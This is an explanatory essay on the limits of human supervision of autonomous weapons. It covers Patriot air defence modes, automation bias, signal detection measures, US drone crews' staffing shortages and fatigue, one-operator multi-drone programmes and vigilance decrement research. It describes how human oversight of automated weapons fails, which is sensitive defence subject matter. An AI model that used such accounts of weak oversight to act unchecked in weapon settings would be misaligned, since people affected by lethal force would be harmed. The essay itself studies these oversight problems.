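# Workload, vigilance and attention limits on supervising autonomous weapons

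## What does supervising an autonomous weapon ask of a person?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Air defence systems that can work this way have been in service for decades, because an incoming missile may leave a crew only a few minutes to respond. In *Meaning-less human control*, Bode and Watts cite an estimate that 89 states operate some kind of air defence system. They examined automated and autonomous features in 28 systems.

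Many armed forces say a person will supervise their autonomous weapons and step in when something is wrong. How well people can do this is largely an empirical question. Experimenters have studied radar watchkeepers, pilots, air traffic controllers and operators of unmanned vehicles, all of whom do closely related work. The record of missile and drone crews provides further evidence.

### One engagement

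One example is the Patriot missile system, which the US Army first fielded in January 1984. According to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), three people staff the control station of a single battery: a tactical control officer, an assistant and a communications operator. The officer and the assistant work directly with the automated system.

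Hawley, who worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, describes the sequence of an engagement in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds outside information that the computer lacks, then works out whether the object is hostile and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. If an aircraft does not answer an electronic identification query, the crew can check its flight history or ask a radar aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches a missile only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

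The crew has very little time to do all of this. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a flight time of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile, the Al Hussein, and three to four minutes for another, the Al Samoud. The crew has less time than that, because flight time is counted from launch and the radar has to find the missile first.

Engineers call this work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. The idea came from space flight. Radio signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it directly, and the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and computers on board. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies Sheridan's account to air defence. In that account, the supervisor has five functions: planning,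 teaching the computer (which mostly means entering settings and instructions), monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened. These functions form loops, in which monitoring usually leads only to more monitoring, intervening leads to new instructions, and the supervisor uses what was learned to make the next plan.

Much of the supervisor's influence comes before any target appears, when the crew chooses the mode and settings. During the watch, the job may shrink to the innermost loop for hours.

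### Approving an attack and vetoing one

Patriot's two modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it allows the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion, then goes ahead. In the MIT slides, these modes have their common names, management by consent and management by exception. Patriot is an autonomous weapon in the sense used here only under management by exception, because management by consent requires a further action from the operator.

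The steps are adjacent on the scale, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. Under consent, no missile launches if the operator is inattentive, which can also be disastrous when the incoming object is real. Under exception, the missile launches whether the operator has checked the target and agrees with the computer or is distracted, asleep, confused or still thinking, and the engagement log looks the same either way.

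Under consent, the operator gets a prompt for each attack, so nobody has to notice unaided that a decision is due. The difficulty is to keep treating each prompt as an open question despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* cites an experiment by the engineer Missy Cummings on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's single recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among operators who only had to approve it.

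In management by exception, where the weapon attacks unless the operator vetoes it, the operator must pick out the one attack that should not happen from a stream of attacks that should, and must do so before the veto period ends. Sharkey argues that a short veto period makes automation bias worse because it leaves no time for doubt. Hawley objects that Patriot's automatic mode gives the crew few points at which they can influence the engagement, so their control is close to all or nothing.

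There is still a real case for the veto. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, a crew that has to approve each shot may be overwhelmed, and even Hawley, who is no enthusiast for automatic operation, accepts that such an attack calls for it. With a veto, the operator has to make a decision only when intervening, rather than for every attack. That means far fewer decisions when the machine is nearly always right, which makes the veto attractive to anyone who wants one person to oversee many weapons.

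### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to what that person can handle, so the same console can overload and underload an operator in a single shift. When tracks multiply on the screen, an overloaded operator skips checks or rushes them. Hawley and colleagues write that designers look for overload first, although underload can be even more troublesome. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Some designers have tried to fix this by making operators keep a log, but operators can fill in a log without taking in what they write.

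Automation tends to reduce workload by giving the operator fewer things to do from moment to moment, and to increase it by adding indicators to watch. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The average workload over such a day might look comfortable. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) recommends a level of automation that keeps the work challenging but manageable. This is sensible advice but hard to follow here, because side duties that relieve the boredom will also compete for attention in the minute of panic unless the operator can drop them instantly.

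A person who is neither bored nor swamped still has to know what is going on. Situation awareness is the usual name for this. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out the standard account by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels, each resting on the one below:

- **Level 1, perception.** The operator takes in the basic facts, such as a track's position, speed and height, and whether it has answered an identification query.
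- **Level 2, comprehension.** The operator grasps what the facts mean together. A fast, descending track that follows a route home for friendly aircraft is probably a friendly aircraft.
- **Level 3, projection.** The operator anticipates what comes next, including where the track will be in thirty seconds.

At each level, a supervisor must be aware of the machine as well as the situation around it. Someone who reads the sky correctly but believes the system is in semi-automatic mode, when it is in automatic, will wrongly expect it to wait. According to Puscas, people can control a system only if they can observe its status, predict its behaviour and influence what it does.

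Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how badly each could damage a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. An inability to combine critical information to maintain situation awareness came second, at 5.6. Automation bias scored only 3.0, although the soldiers with the deepest technical training worried about it more than others. The sample was small, and the scores reflect opinions about harm rather than measurements of it. People also have trouble noticing their own automation bias, so its low score is weak evidence that it does little damage.

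### Hits, misses and false alarms

Checking a machine's work means using imperfect evidence to tell its mistakes from its correct decisions. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1950s, provides a way to measure how well someone does this. An observer faces a series of cases and reports whether each one contains a signal. For the supervisor of a weapon, the signal is a mistake by the machine rather than the enemy missile, which the radar detects. The supervisor reports a mistake by stopping the weapon's attack.

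Take a hypothetical operator who reviews 1,000 attacks that a machine proposes. The machine is wrong in 100 of them.

| | Operator stops the attack | Operator lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is wrong (100 cases)** | Hit: 84 | Miss: 16 |
| **Machine is right (900 cases)** | False alarm: 143 | Correct rejection: 757 |

The hit rate is 84 out of 100, or 84%. The false-alarm rate is 143 out of 900, or about 16%. Neither rate means much alone, because an operator who stopped every attack would have a hit rate of 100% but would let every incoming missile through.

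The theory supposes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence that the machine is wrong. Mistaken attacks give more of it on average than sound ones, but the amount varies from case to case, so the two sets of cases form overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It expresses how well the observer can tell a signal from a non-signal. The criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal. If the curves have the same width, both quantities follow from the two rates:

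d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve; z(0.84) is about +1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The operator in the table therefore has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a criterion, c, of 0. A criterion of zero lies midway between the two curves, and a positive criterion means that the observer demands more evidence than at zero.

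Now suppose the operator becomes reluctant to interfere, and the criterion rises from 0 to 1. Sensitivity stays at 2, so the operator can still tell the machine's mistakes from its correct decisions as well as before. False alarms fall from 143 to about 20, but hits also fall, from 84 to 50, so half of the machine's mistakes go through.

Another operator's criterion stays at 0, but their sensitivity has halved from 2 to 1, perhaps because of a worse display. This person catches 69 of the 100 mistakes and wrongly stops about 278 sound attacks. Both operators miss more mistakes than the original one did, but the causes and remedies differ. Better sensors or a clearer display may raise sensitivity, while orders, incentives and expectations mainly shift the criterion.

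The original operator's record also shows why a criterion might drift upwards. Of the 227 attacks the operator stopped, 143 were sound. A commander who sees those figures while missiles are coming in has good reason to tell the crew to trust the system more. The crew can comply at once by raising the criterion, but they will then miss more of the attacks they should stop.

### Meaningful human control

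Meaningful human control is the proposed standard that people must keep real, not merely formal, control over the use of force. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* says the phrase first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, and that experts do not agree on the threshold. The International Committee of the Red Cross was still using the phrase in November 2026, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons wrote "context-appropriate human judgement and control" into their draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The United States refused the term "human control" in March 2026 and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Sharkey turns the standard into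 five conditions. A commander or operator should be fully aware of the target area when starting a specific attack, be able to perceive and react to changes since the planning, take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

Some ways of controlling a weapon don't require anyone's attention during the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of control: controls on the weapon's parameters, such as its permitted targets and area of operation; controls on the environment, such as keeping civilians out; and controls through human–machine interaction. A working limit on the area of operation holds even if the operator isn't paying attention, though people still have to choose a suitable limit beforehand.

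Sharkey's conditions are mostly of the interactive kind. Awareness of the target area is situation awareness, which an operator can lose at any of the three levels. Noticing that a school bus has entered the area since the attack was planned is a detection task, with a hit rate and a miss rate. Time to deliberate depends partly on the length of the veto window and partly on whether the operator is free to use it, since six other tracks on the screen may take up that time. Engineers can build and test an abort switch as the means to stop an attack, but someone still has to notice the mistake, understand it and find the evidence strong enough to act on while there is still time. The UN draft calls for a weapon to allow timely deactivation "and/or" contain mechanisms such as self-destruction or self-deactivation. If a weapon is set to shut itself down after ten minutes, no one has to trigger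 the shutdown, but the timer cannot detect a school bus that enters the area in the third minute.

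## What has flying armed drones shown about staffing, shifts and fatigue?

A weapon that operates around the clock needs a supervisor on duty the whole time. The US Air Force has staffed round-the-clock drone operations for more than twenty years, first with the MQ-1 Predator, retired in 2018, and then with the MQ-9 Reaper. Neither drone is an autonomous weapon, because a crew has to fire each missile, but the rest of the job is closer to supervision. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) describes it as mostly passive monitoring, in which the crew watches a highly automated system and stays alert for malfunctions.

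### How many people does one patrol take?

Each Reaper has a crew of two. The pilot, usually an officer, flies the aircraft, and an enlisted sensor operator controls its cameras and other sensors. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that one Air Force crew at an airfield overseas handles take-off and landing, while another in the United States flies the rest of the mission over a data link.

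A manned aircraft has to land before its crew is exhausted, but a drone can stay up until its fuel runs low because fresh crews can take over the controls. A navigator retraining as a Predator pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a drone therefore needs more people per sortie than a manned aircraft.

The Air Force counts this work in combat air patrols, also called combat lines. One patrol keeps a drone in the air nearly continuously, 24 hours a day, including flying time to and from the target area. Each patrol requires about four aircraft, one of which stays in the United States for training. If the target is far from the airfield, one patrol may not be enough to keep the target in view all day.

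Keeping a patrol going around the clock takes at least 4.5 crews by a rough calculation, with no allowance for leave, illness or training. In March 2016 General Hawk Carlisle, then head of Air Combat Command, told senators that crews worked ten-hour days in a nine-day cycle, with six days of flying, one of other duties and two off (Stanley, *COMACC addresses RPA health to Senate Armed Services Committee*). If eight hours of each flying day go to the patrol and the rest to briefings and handovers, each crew covers six of the 27 eight-hour shifts in the cycle.

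The official requirement is more than twice as high. GAO traced its origin in an April 2014 audit. The Air Force had provisionally set the number at ten pilots per patrol, based on commanders' experience, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought this was too many. A 2008 staffing study then recommended nine, but the Air Force kept ten. Headquarters officials later told the auditors that even ten was probably too few, because the study had left out launching and recovering the aircraft, flight-safety evaluations and some administrative work.

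Drone units' actual staffing was lower still, at 7 to 8.5 pilots per patrol and at times only six. The table shows the resulting workload for the average pilot, assuming each patrol runs all 168 hours of the week.

| Pilots per patrol | Average hours at the controls per pilot per week |
|---|---|
| 10 (official requirement) | 16.8 |
| 8.5 (upper end of the usual range) | 19.8 |
| 7 (lower end of the usual range) | 24.0 |
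| 6 (lowest level reported) | 28.0 |

Although many people spend more than 28 hours a week at a screen, these figures understate the workload of pilots on duty, because the averages include pilots who are on leave, ill or in training, and flying is only part of the job. If a unit drops from ten pilots to six and has to fly the same total hours, each remaining pilot flies two-thirds more, and the extra time has to come out of training, administrative work or rest.

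Pilots are also a small part of the total. The Air Force calculated that it needed 1,600 to 1,650 of them to sustain 65 patrols, or about 25 per patrol, including commanders, instructors and headquarters staff. The 432nd Wing, which flies Predators and Reapers, lists more than 30 career fields that support each patrol, including maintainers, intelligence specialists and weather forecasters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a total of about 170 people for one Predator or Reaper patrol. An Air Force spokesman told the magazine that the number for the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, was about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts. Carlisle's 2016 figure of almost 8,000 people for 60 patrols works out at about 130 each. The counts probably differ in whom they include, but all are well over 100 people per patrol.

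### Demand outran the crews

The Air Force was flying 12 drone patrols in 2006, 33 by 2008 and 60 by 2015. To keep up, it extended pilots' drone assignments indefinitely, called up reservists and postponed the opening of an advanced weapons school. It also moved instructors from the training unit to operational squadrons, which increased flying immediately but left it with fewer new pilots later.

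Air Force headquarters officials told GAO that they had sometimes turned down requests for more patrols because the added patrols would push crew ratios too low. They said the Joint Staff, which settles such disputes, had overruled some of these refusals. Air Force instructions warned that too low a ratio reduces combat capability and flight safety, but the service had never set a minimum number of pilots per patrol, so nobody could point to the level at which a patrol became too risky to fly.

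Recruitment only slightly narrowed the US Air Force's shortage of drone pilots. In August 2015 the Air Force had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded posts, a gap of 22%. By September 2019 it had 1,320 pilots, 45% more, but the number of posts had grown to 1,652 and the gap was still 20%. Among sensor operators, the gap grew from under 10% in 2016 to 28% in 2019.

Training suffered most. In fiscal year 2013, one drone unit flew about 19,600 hours of combat missions and about 940 hours of training missions. At Holloman Air Force Base, the largest school for Reaper crews, 75% of pilot instructor posts and 58% of sensor-operator instructor posts were filled in September 2019. The true shortage was worse, because the Air Force had calculated the number of posts for a 49-day course and the course had grown to 83 days. Training commanders responded by suspending about 15% of the syllabus.

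Operators meet few serious malfunctions during ordinary missions and have to learn about most of them in training. A crew that spends 95% of its hours on live missions therefore gets plenty of practice at watching but little at handling rare failures. The Patriot soldiers whom Drzymala and colleagues interviewed ranked an incomplete understanding of the system as the most damaging of eight problems.

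Overwork also made the shortage worse. Carlisle told the senators that the pace was taxing crews "beyond their limits" and that people were leaving at an extremely high rate, which left more work for those who stayed. Private contractors were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year. Special pay and bonuses helped somewhat. After the Air Force introduced them, the re-enlistment rate among first-term sensor operators rose from 42% in fiscal year 2017 to 64% in the first part of fiscal year 2019. But senior sensor operators told the auditors that the payments were too small to affect their own decisions.

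### What did a shift do to the crews?

In April and May 2005, Thompson, Tvaryanas and colleagues studied 28 members of a Predator squadron in Nevada: 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence specialists. The squadron supported operations in Iraq and Afghanistan in three shifts, starting at 06:30, 14:30 and 22:30.

The researchers tested people just before and just after a shift. In a ten-minute reaction test, participants pressed a button whenever a signal appeared, and the researchers counted every response slower than half a second as a lapse. Participants also did short sums. Pilots flew a simulated Predator through a 90-second manoeuvre that required them to descend 300 feet, speed up by five knots and turn 90 degrees, all at a constant rate.

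Crews' alertness, cognitive performance and piloting all got worse over a shift, whatever the time of day. The declines tended to be greater on the day and night shifts than on the evening shift. They also tended to be greater among people who changed shifts often, but this comparison is weak because pilots changed shifts every one to two weeks and sensor operators every 90 days, so their jobs could explain the difference. The researchers also had to test crews whenever they were free, because the crews were flying real missions.

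The researchers also compared the squadron with 44 crew members of AWACS aircraft, the manned radar planes that direct air operations. These crews were hard-pressed too, deploying often and for long periods. On a survey measure of shift work sleep disorder, in which working hours cause persistent sleepiness or insomnia, 54% of the drone personnel met the criteria, against 7% of the AWACS crews. A questionnaire is not enough to diagnose the disorder. The groups were also small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but it is too large to put down to chance.

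The Air Force's limits on flying time did not prevent the problem. Every pilot and sensor operator in the study was within the 30-day and 90-day limits, and those who met the criteria for the sleep disorder had flown no more hours than those who did not. Limiting flying hours makes sense for pilots who rest between flights, but it doesn't account for the time of day they fly.

Total sleep was not obviously too low either. Wrist monitors recorded an average of 7.1 hours a day. In December 2006, Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 66 Predator pilots and sensor operators at the same site, who reported an average of 6.4 hours (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System*, 2008). Poor sleep quality predicted fatigue in this group, but hours of sleep did not after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The same number of hours is less restorative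 when people sleep by day or at constantly changing times.

Nearly half of the 66 respondents scored above the level of daytime sleepiness at which researchers expect job performance and safety to suffer. About 41% said they had a moderate or high chance of falling asleep in the control station during a very boring period, and only 26% said it would never happen. Participation was voluntary, so tired people may have been more likely to respond. But members of an armed squadron have little reason to exaggerate how likely they are to doze off at work.

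The survey found no sign that crews get used to shift work. Each additional month of it was associated with about 10% higher odds of scoring above the sleepiness threshold. Because the survey questioned crews only once, it can't show that the additional months caused the sleepiness.

### What fatigue does to a supervisor

Fatigue slows people down unevenly. Thompson and colleagues, summarising earlier research, list longer response times, missed signals, more errors in decisions and brief gaps in attention. A tired operator may respond normally for several minutes and then miss something obvious. A clearer display may raise sensitivity, but it does not help during a lapse, because the operator is not taking in the screen. These effects add to the decline in attention that even rested people show during a single watch.

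The harm a lapse does depends on how the operator's job is set up. If the operator has a minute to veto an attack, a half-second lapse is harmless, but a two-minute doze takes up the whole minute. The 41% who thought they might well doze off were working in pairs, with a system that could not fire unless they were awake. A lone supervisor under management by exception has no partner, and the system will attack unless the supervisor vetoes it.

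Boredom adds to the problem. Predator crews rated their work as at least moderately boring, and those who were more bored responded more slowly. It isn't clear whether boredom caused the slower responses, since tired people may also find a dull job duller. Boredom and fatigue tend to occur together because the quietest hours of a patrol are often when crews are naturally sleepiest.

Shorter spells at the controls may help. Both research teams cite a small study of Army drone operators that compared flights of eight to ten hours with flights of three hours (Barnes and Matz, 1998). At night, operators on the long flights became worse at detecting and recognising targets and reacted more slowly, while those on the short flights showed no such change. A computer simulation of Army crews by Walters and colleagues (2002) predicted almost three times as many mishaps with tired crews as with rested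 ones, but nobody had checked the prediction against real flights.

### Could better shifts fix it?

After the 2005 study, the Predator squadron changed its schedule. Pilots now changed shifts monthly instead of weekly, which gave their body clocks more time to adjust, and everyone worked six days and then had three off. The researchers surveyed the crews in December 2006 and found fatigue essentially unchanged, although they had expected it to fall.

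Tvaryanas and colleagues then looked for a better schedule using a computer model that predicts how well people will perform based on when they sleep and the time of day. They simulated 180 days of the monthly rotation, a rapid rotation with two days on each shift, and permanent night shifts. Permanent nights did as well as the monthly rotation and better than the rapid rotation, but only if crew members also slept by day on their days off. If they went back to normal hours on those days, permanent nights were no better than the rapid rotation.

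Few people with families will sleep through their days off. In the survey, 26% of respondents often kept to their working sleep times on days off, and 24% never did. One crew member later told auditors, "I destroy my circadian rhythm to spend time with my kids." Crews will mostly not follow a schedule that works only if they give up their home life. The survey also found that crew members with too little time for family, friends and recreation were more fatigued.

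Another option was to give each person fewer night shifts in a row. The usual advice is as few as possible, ideally one, followed by 24 hours off. The squadron didn't have enough people to do this. It had 6.8 crews for each control station, while Air Combat Command required 12 at the time. Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that the root problem was the staff shortage, since no shift schedule could allow enough time for recovery.

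That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on a model and a failed redesign. Nobody gave the squadron 12 crews per station to see whether fatigue fell. A policy the Air Force approved in January 2017 would have come closer to a test. Under "combat-to-dwell", units would alternate between periods of combat and periods for training, study and leave. The Air Force planned to fully implement the policy in fiscal year 2024, but GAO found in 2020 that the service had no measure for determining whether it would have enough people by then.

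Many of the old problems persisted. In 2019 the auditors held 14 discussion groups with 105 pilots and sensor operators at three bases. In 12 of the groups, participants said it was hard to get enough sleep. Their shifts changed every five to eight weeks, although specialists at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada advised changing them every three to four months. The Air Force had started an initiative to lengthen the interval to between four and six months and had marked it as complete, which an official said meant that the responsible office had passed the matter to another part of the Air Force.

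Rules on rest depend on honest reporting as well. Crew members must tell their leaders if something interrupts their rest period, and then they may not fly until they have had a new one. Health officials at one base said that crews often fail to report accurately how much rest they get. Participants in one discussion group agreed, explaining that if they stopped flying, the work would fall on their colleagues. A tired pilot in a fully staffed squadron can stay home without hurting anyone, but when there are only six pilots per patrol, colleagues lose sleep to cover the absence.

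### Long hours and watching people die

Drone crews also kill people, often after watching them for hours or days, and then keep watching to count the dead. One participant in the discussion groups contrasted this with an F-16 pilot, who drops a bomb and leaves. In 13 of the 14 groups, participants said that witnessing or causing violence harmed them psychologically. In ten, they said that some crew members had not understood at first that the job would involve killing.

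It is hard to separate this harm from that of the working hours, because the same people experience both. Comparing them with AWACS crews doesn't separate the two, since those crews neither worked the Predator squadron's shifts nor watched its strikes. A better clue is that, in an Air Force survey of shift workers, maintenance personnel reported as much fatigue as aircrew did, and fatigue was higher in the drone squadron than in a manned one regardless of job. Workload and staffing can explain fatigue among maintenance personnel, who don't watch the strikes.

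Crews' own accounts of stress support this. In a 2011 study summarised by GAO, Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas of the Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine asked Predator and Reaper operators what caused their stress at work. The most common answers included long hours, too few staff, changing shifts, remote bases and uncomfortable workstations, complaints that overworked night-shift staff in almost any industry might make.

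Studies have found serious trauma symptoms in a minority of drone operators. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues surveyed 1,084 operators for *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (2014) and found that 4.3% reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the 10% to 18% other researchers had found in troops returning from deployment. The rate in the operators' medical records was under 1%, so most of those affected had probably not been diagnosed.

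Otto and Webber (2013), in *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, compared recorded mental health diagnoses and counselling among 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Drone pilots had a higher rate, at 25.0 cases per 1,000 person-years against 15.9, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems. This is good evidence that drone pilots do not develop mental health problems far more often than other combat pilots, but weaker evidence that they are well, because pilots of every kind may avoid a diagnosis that could stop them from flying. The study also did not cover sensor operators, who keep the camera on the target.

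Long hours and bad shifts probably account for most of the exhaustion, and exposure to killing adds severe distress for some crew members. The two can make each other worse, since people who sleep badly cope less well with what they have seen. More crews and better shifts would help with exhaustion, but someone troubled by a strike may need a psychologist or a chaplain. At one base, the auditors met a chaplain and medical officials who lacked the security clearance to visit crews at work. At Creech, a psychologist's post had been empty for nine months.

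If a weapon selects and attacks targets itself, its supervisor may see fewer deaths close up and suffer less for it, but would still work equally long night shifts. The crews in these studies drove home after work. Many Ukrainian drone crews operate within range of enemy fire, which adds danger and broken sleep that American crews in Nevada did not face.

### One pilot, several aircraft

In the late 2000s the Air Force had too few pilots for a growing number of patrols, so it pursued multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot would fly up to four drones.

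At ten pilots per patrol, 60 patrols need 600 pilots. If one pilot can fly four aircraft, the same patrols need 15 control stations and 150 pilots. That would save 450 pilots, more than twice the shortfall of just over 200 that Carlisle reported in 2016. But somebody would still have to point each aircraft's camera, and the analysts would have as much video to watch.

The arrangement also depends on the aircraft needing attention at different times. A pilot may be able to manage four drones while they are all flying to their destinations. If one starts to follow a target, the pilot has to concentrate on that drone, and either someone else takes over the other three or nobody is watching them. If the Air Force keeps spare pilots ready for such moments, it loses part of the saving. Researchers' estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle depend heavily on how often the vehicles need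 help.

Multi-aircraft control never became the normal way to fly Predators and Reapers. In 2014 the Air Force still based its staffing on ten pilots per patrol, and in 2020 GAO described a crew of two for each Reaper. The Air Force dealt with the shortage mainly by recruiting and retaining more people, and by cutting patrols from 65 to 60 so it could send pilots back to the training unit as instructors.

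The idea returned on a larger scale on 13 January 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". According to DIU (2026), the software should turn a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet of autonomous vehicles. Companies go through increasingly difficult stages and drop out if they fail one. The Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group are partners.

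On 19 November 2026 the department said that the programme had advanced and would let a single operator direct different kinds of vehicles in more than one domain, such as air and sea, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy official working on unmanned systems said that it would "cut operator workload". The department plans to publish the results when the challenge ends. Industry is moving in the same direction. In June 2026 the Israeli drone maker Aeronautics said that it had demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

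The claim about workload may well be true for each vehicle, since telling a group of drones in plain language to search a harbour must be easier than clicking through menus for every one. But a commander who can direct a drone with a tenth of the effort may be given ten times as many drones, and the department wants the software because its fleet is growing. The operator also has to follow what the vehicles are doing, and a short order leaves more details to the machine, so there is more to check.

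Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said in January that the human must always clearly understand what the system is doing and why. In the same statement, he called for faster operations to overwhelm adversaries, which leaves the operator less time to reach that understanding. Neither announcement specifies how many vehicles one person will direct, how long a shift will last or how reliably the operator should notice a mistake.

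By the Air Force's standard, a console staffed around the clock takes about ten people, whether it controls one vehicle or forty. If software lets one operator supervise many vehicles, an armed force could use the operators it saves to give each console enough people for proper rest. It could also buy more drones and keep the consoles as thinly staffed as the Predator squadrons were. One operator who dozed off on a night shift would then leave forty vehicles unsupervised.

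## How long can a person keep watching for something that rarely happens?

The drone crews in Nevada were less alert at the end of a shift than at the start, but even a rested person begins to miss things much sooner, often within half an hour. People miss more occasional signals the longer they keep watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

Research on this question began with a wartime problem. British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and a radar observer on board watched a screen for the small blip that meant a submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, these observers had extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard, but they still missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The submarines they missed were free to attack Allied ships. In 1943 the British authorities commissioned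 the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why the observers' performance declined, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth built a simple imitation of the radar task. *Vigilance*, See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a blank clock face with a black pointer that moved 0.3 inches every second. Roughly once in every 100 to 150 moves, the pointer moved 0.6 inches instead, and the participant had to press a key.

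Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes conditions in which participants watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Two further groups did the two-hour watch, one with a telephone that might ring with instructions and the other with a second display.

Participants detected about 10% fewer double jumps after the first half-hour, and their performance declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Later experiments with many other tasks found a similar pattern. According to See, the decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes. An armed force that cut its watches from four hours to one would therefore avoid little of this decline, although shorter watches would still reduce fatigue.

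How much people miss also depends heavily on how well they detect signals at the start. Teichner (1972) compared 37 studies that used simple signals and found that detection depended primarily on this initial level, along with factors such as the nature of the signal. If a display makes mistakes hard to see in the first minute, the people watching it will also detect them poorly in the second hour.

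### What brought performance back?

People recovered fully after the half-hour break. Those who were waiting for a telephone call did worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when a message after an hour encouraged them to try harder.

Results from the group with the second display suggest that encouragement doesn't work. The experimenter told these participants to be on high alert and expect more signals after an hour, when an aircraft on the display would supposedly enter a danger zone, but this made no difference. In their history of the research, *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the telephone result to the interruption and conclude that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. They are probably right, but the call both interrupted people and urged them on, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

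Much shorter interruptions can also help. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, participants watched a similar clock while also responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they missed more double jumps and responded more slowly to the lights as time went on. A 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. According to See's review, caffeine and chewing gum also reduce the decrement, and pairs of observers detect more than one observer alone. Mackworth found that amphetamines helped in the short term.

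Breaks are the most dependable of these remedies, but they require more staff. If nobody may watch for more than half an hour without a half-hour rest, each console needs two operators on duty at all times. The US Air Force's standard of about ten people for each round-the-clock position would become about twenty, unless operators could do other useful work during their breaks from watching.

Feedback on performance also reduced or eliminated the decline. Experimenters can easily give feedback because they know when every double jump occurred. The supervisor of a weapon may learn only days later, or never, whether an attack was a mistake, so there is often no feedback to give during the watch.

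In 1952, the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test on several nights in a row without sleep, and his scores did not get worse. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, he had stopped watching and instead paced the room counting ticks, then checked whether the pointer had gone further than his count. The test accepted responses up to 15 seconds late, so he usually pressed the key in time.

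Shackel's trick worked because a double jump left the pointer one step ahead of where it should have been, so he didn't need to be looking when it jumped. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people show no decline over time when a signal stays visible. A console can therefore keep an alert on the screen until someone responds, but this helps only with mistakes that the machine can flag. If the computer has confidently classified an airliner as a missile, there is no alert to keep on the screen, and under management by exception the operator loses the chance to stop the attack when the veto period ends.

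### Lost sensitivity, more caution or no attention?

Mackworth measured only how many signals people detected. That number could fall because observers became less able to tell signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity, or d′), because they adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, or because they weren't attending to the display part of the time.

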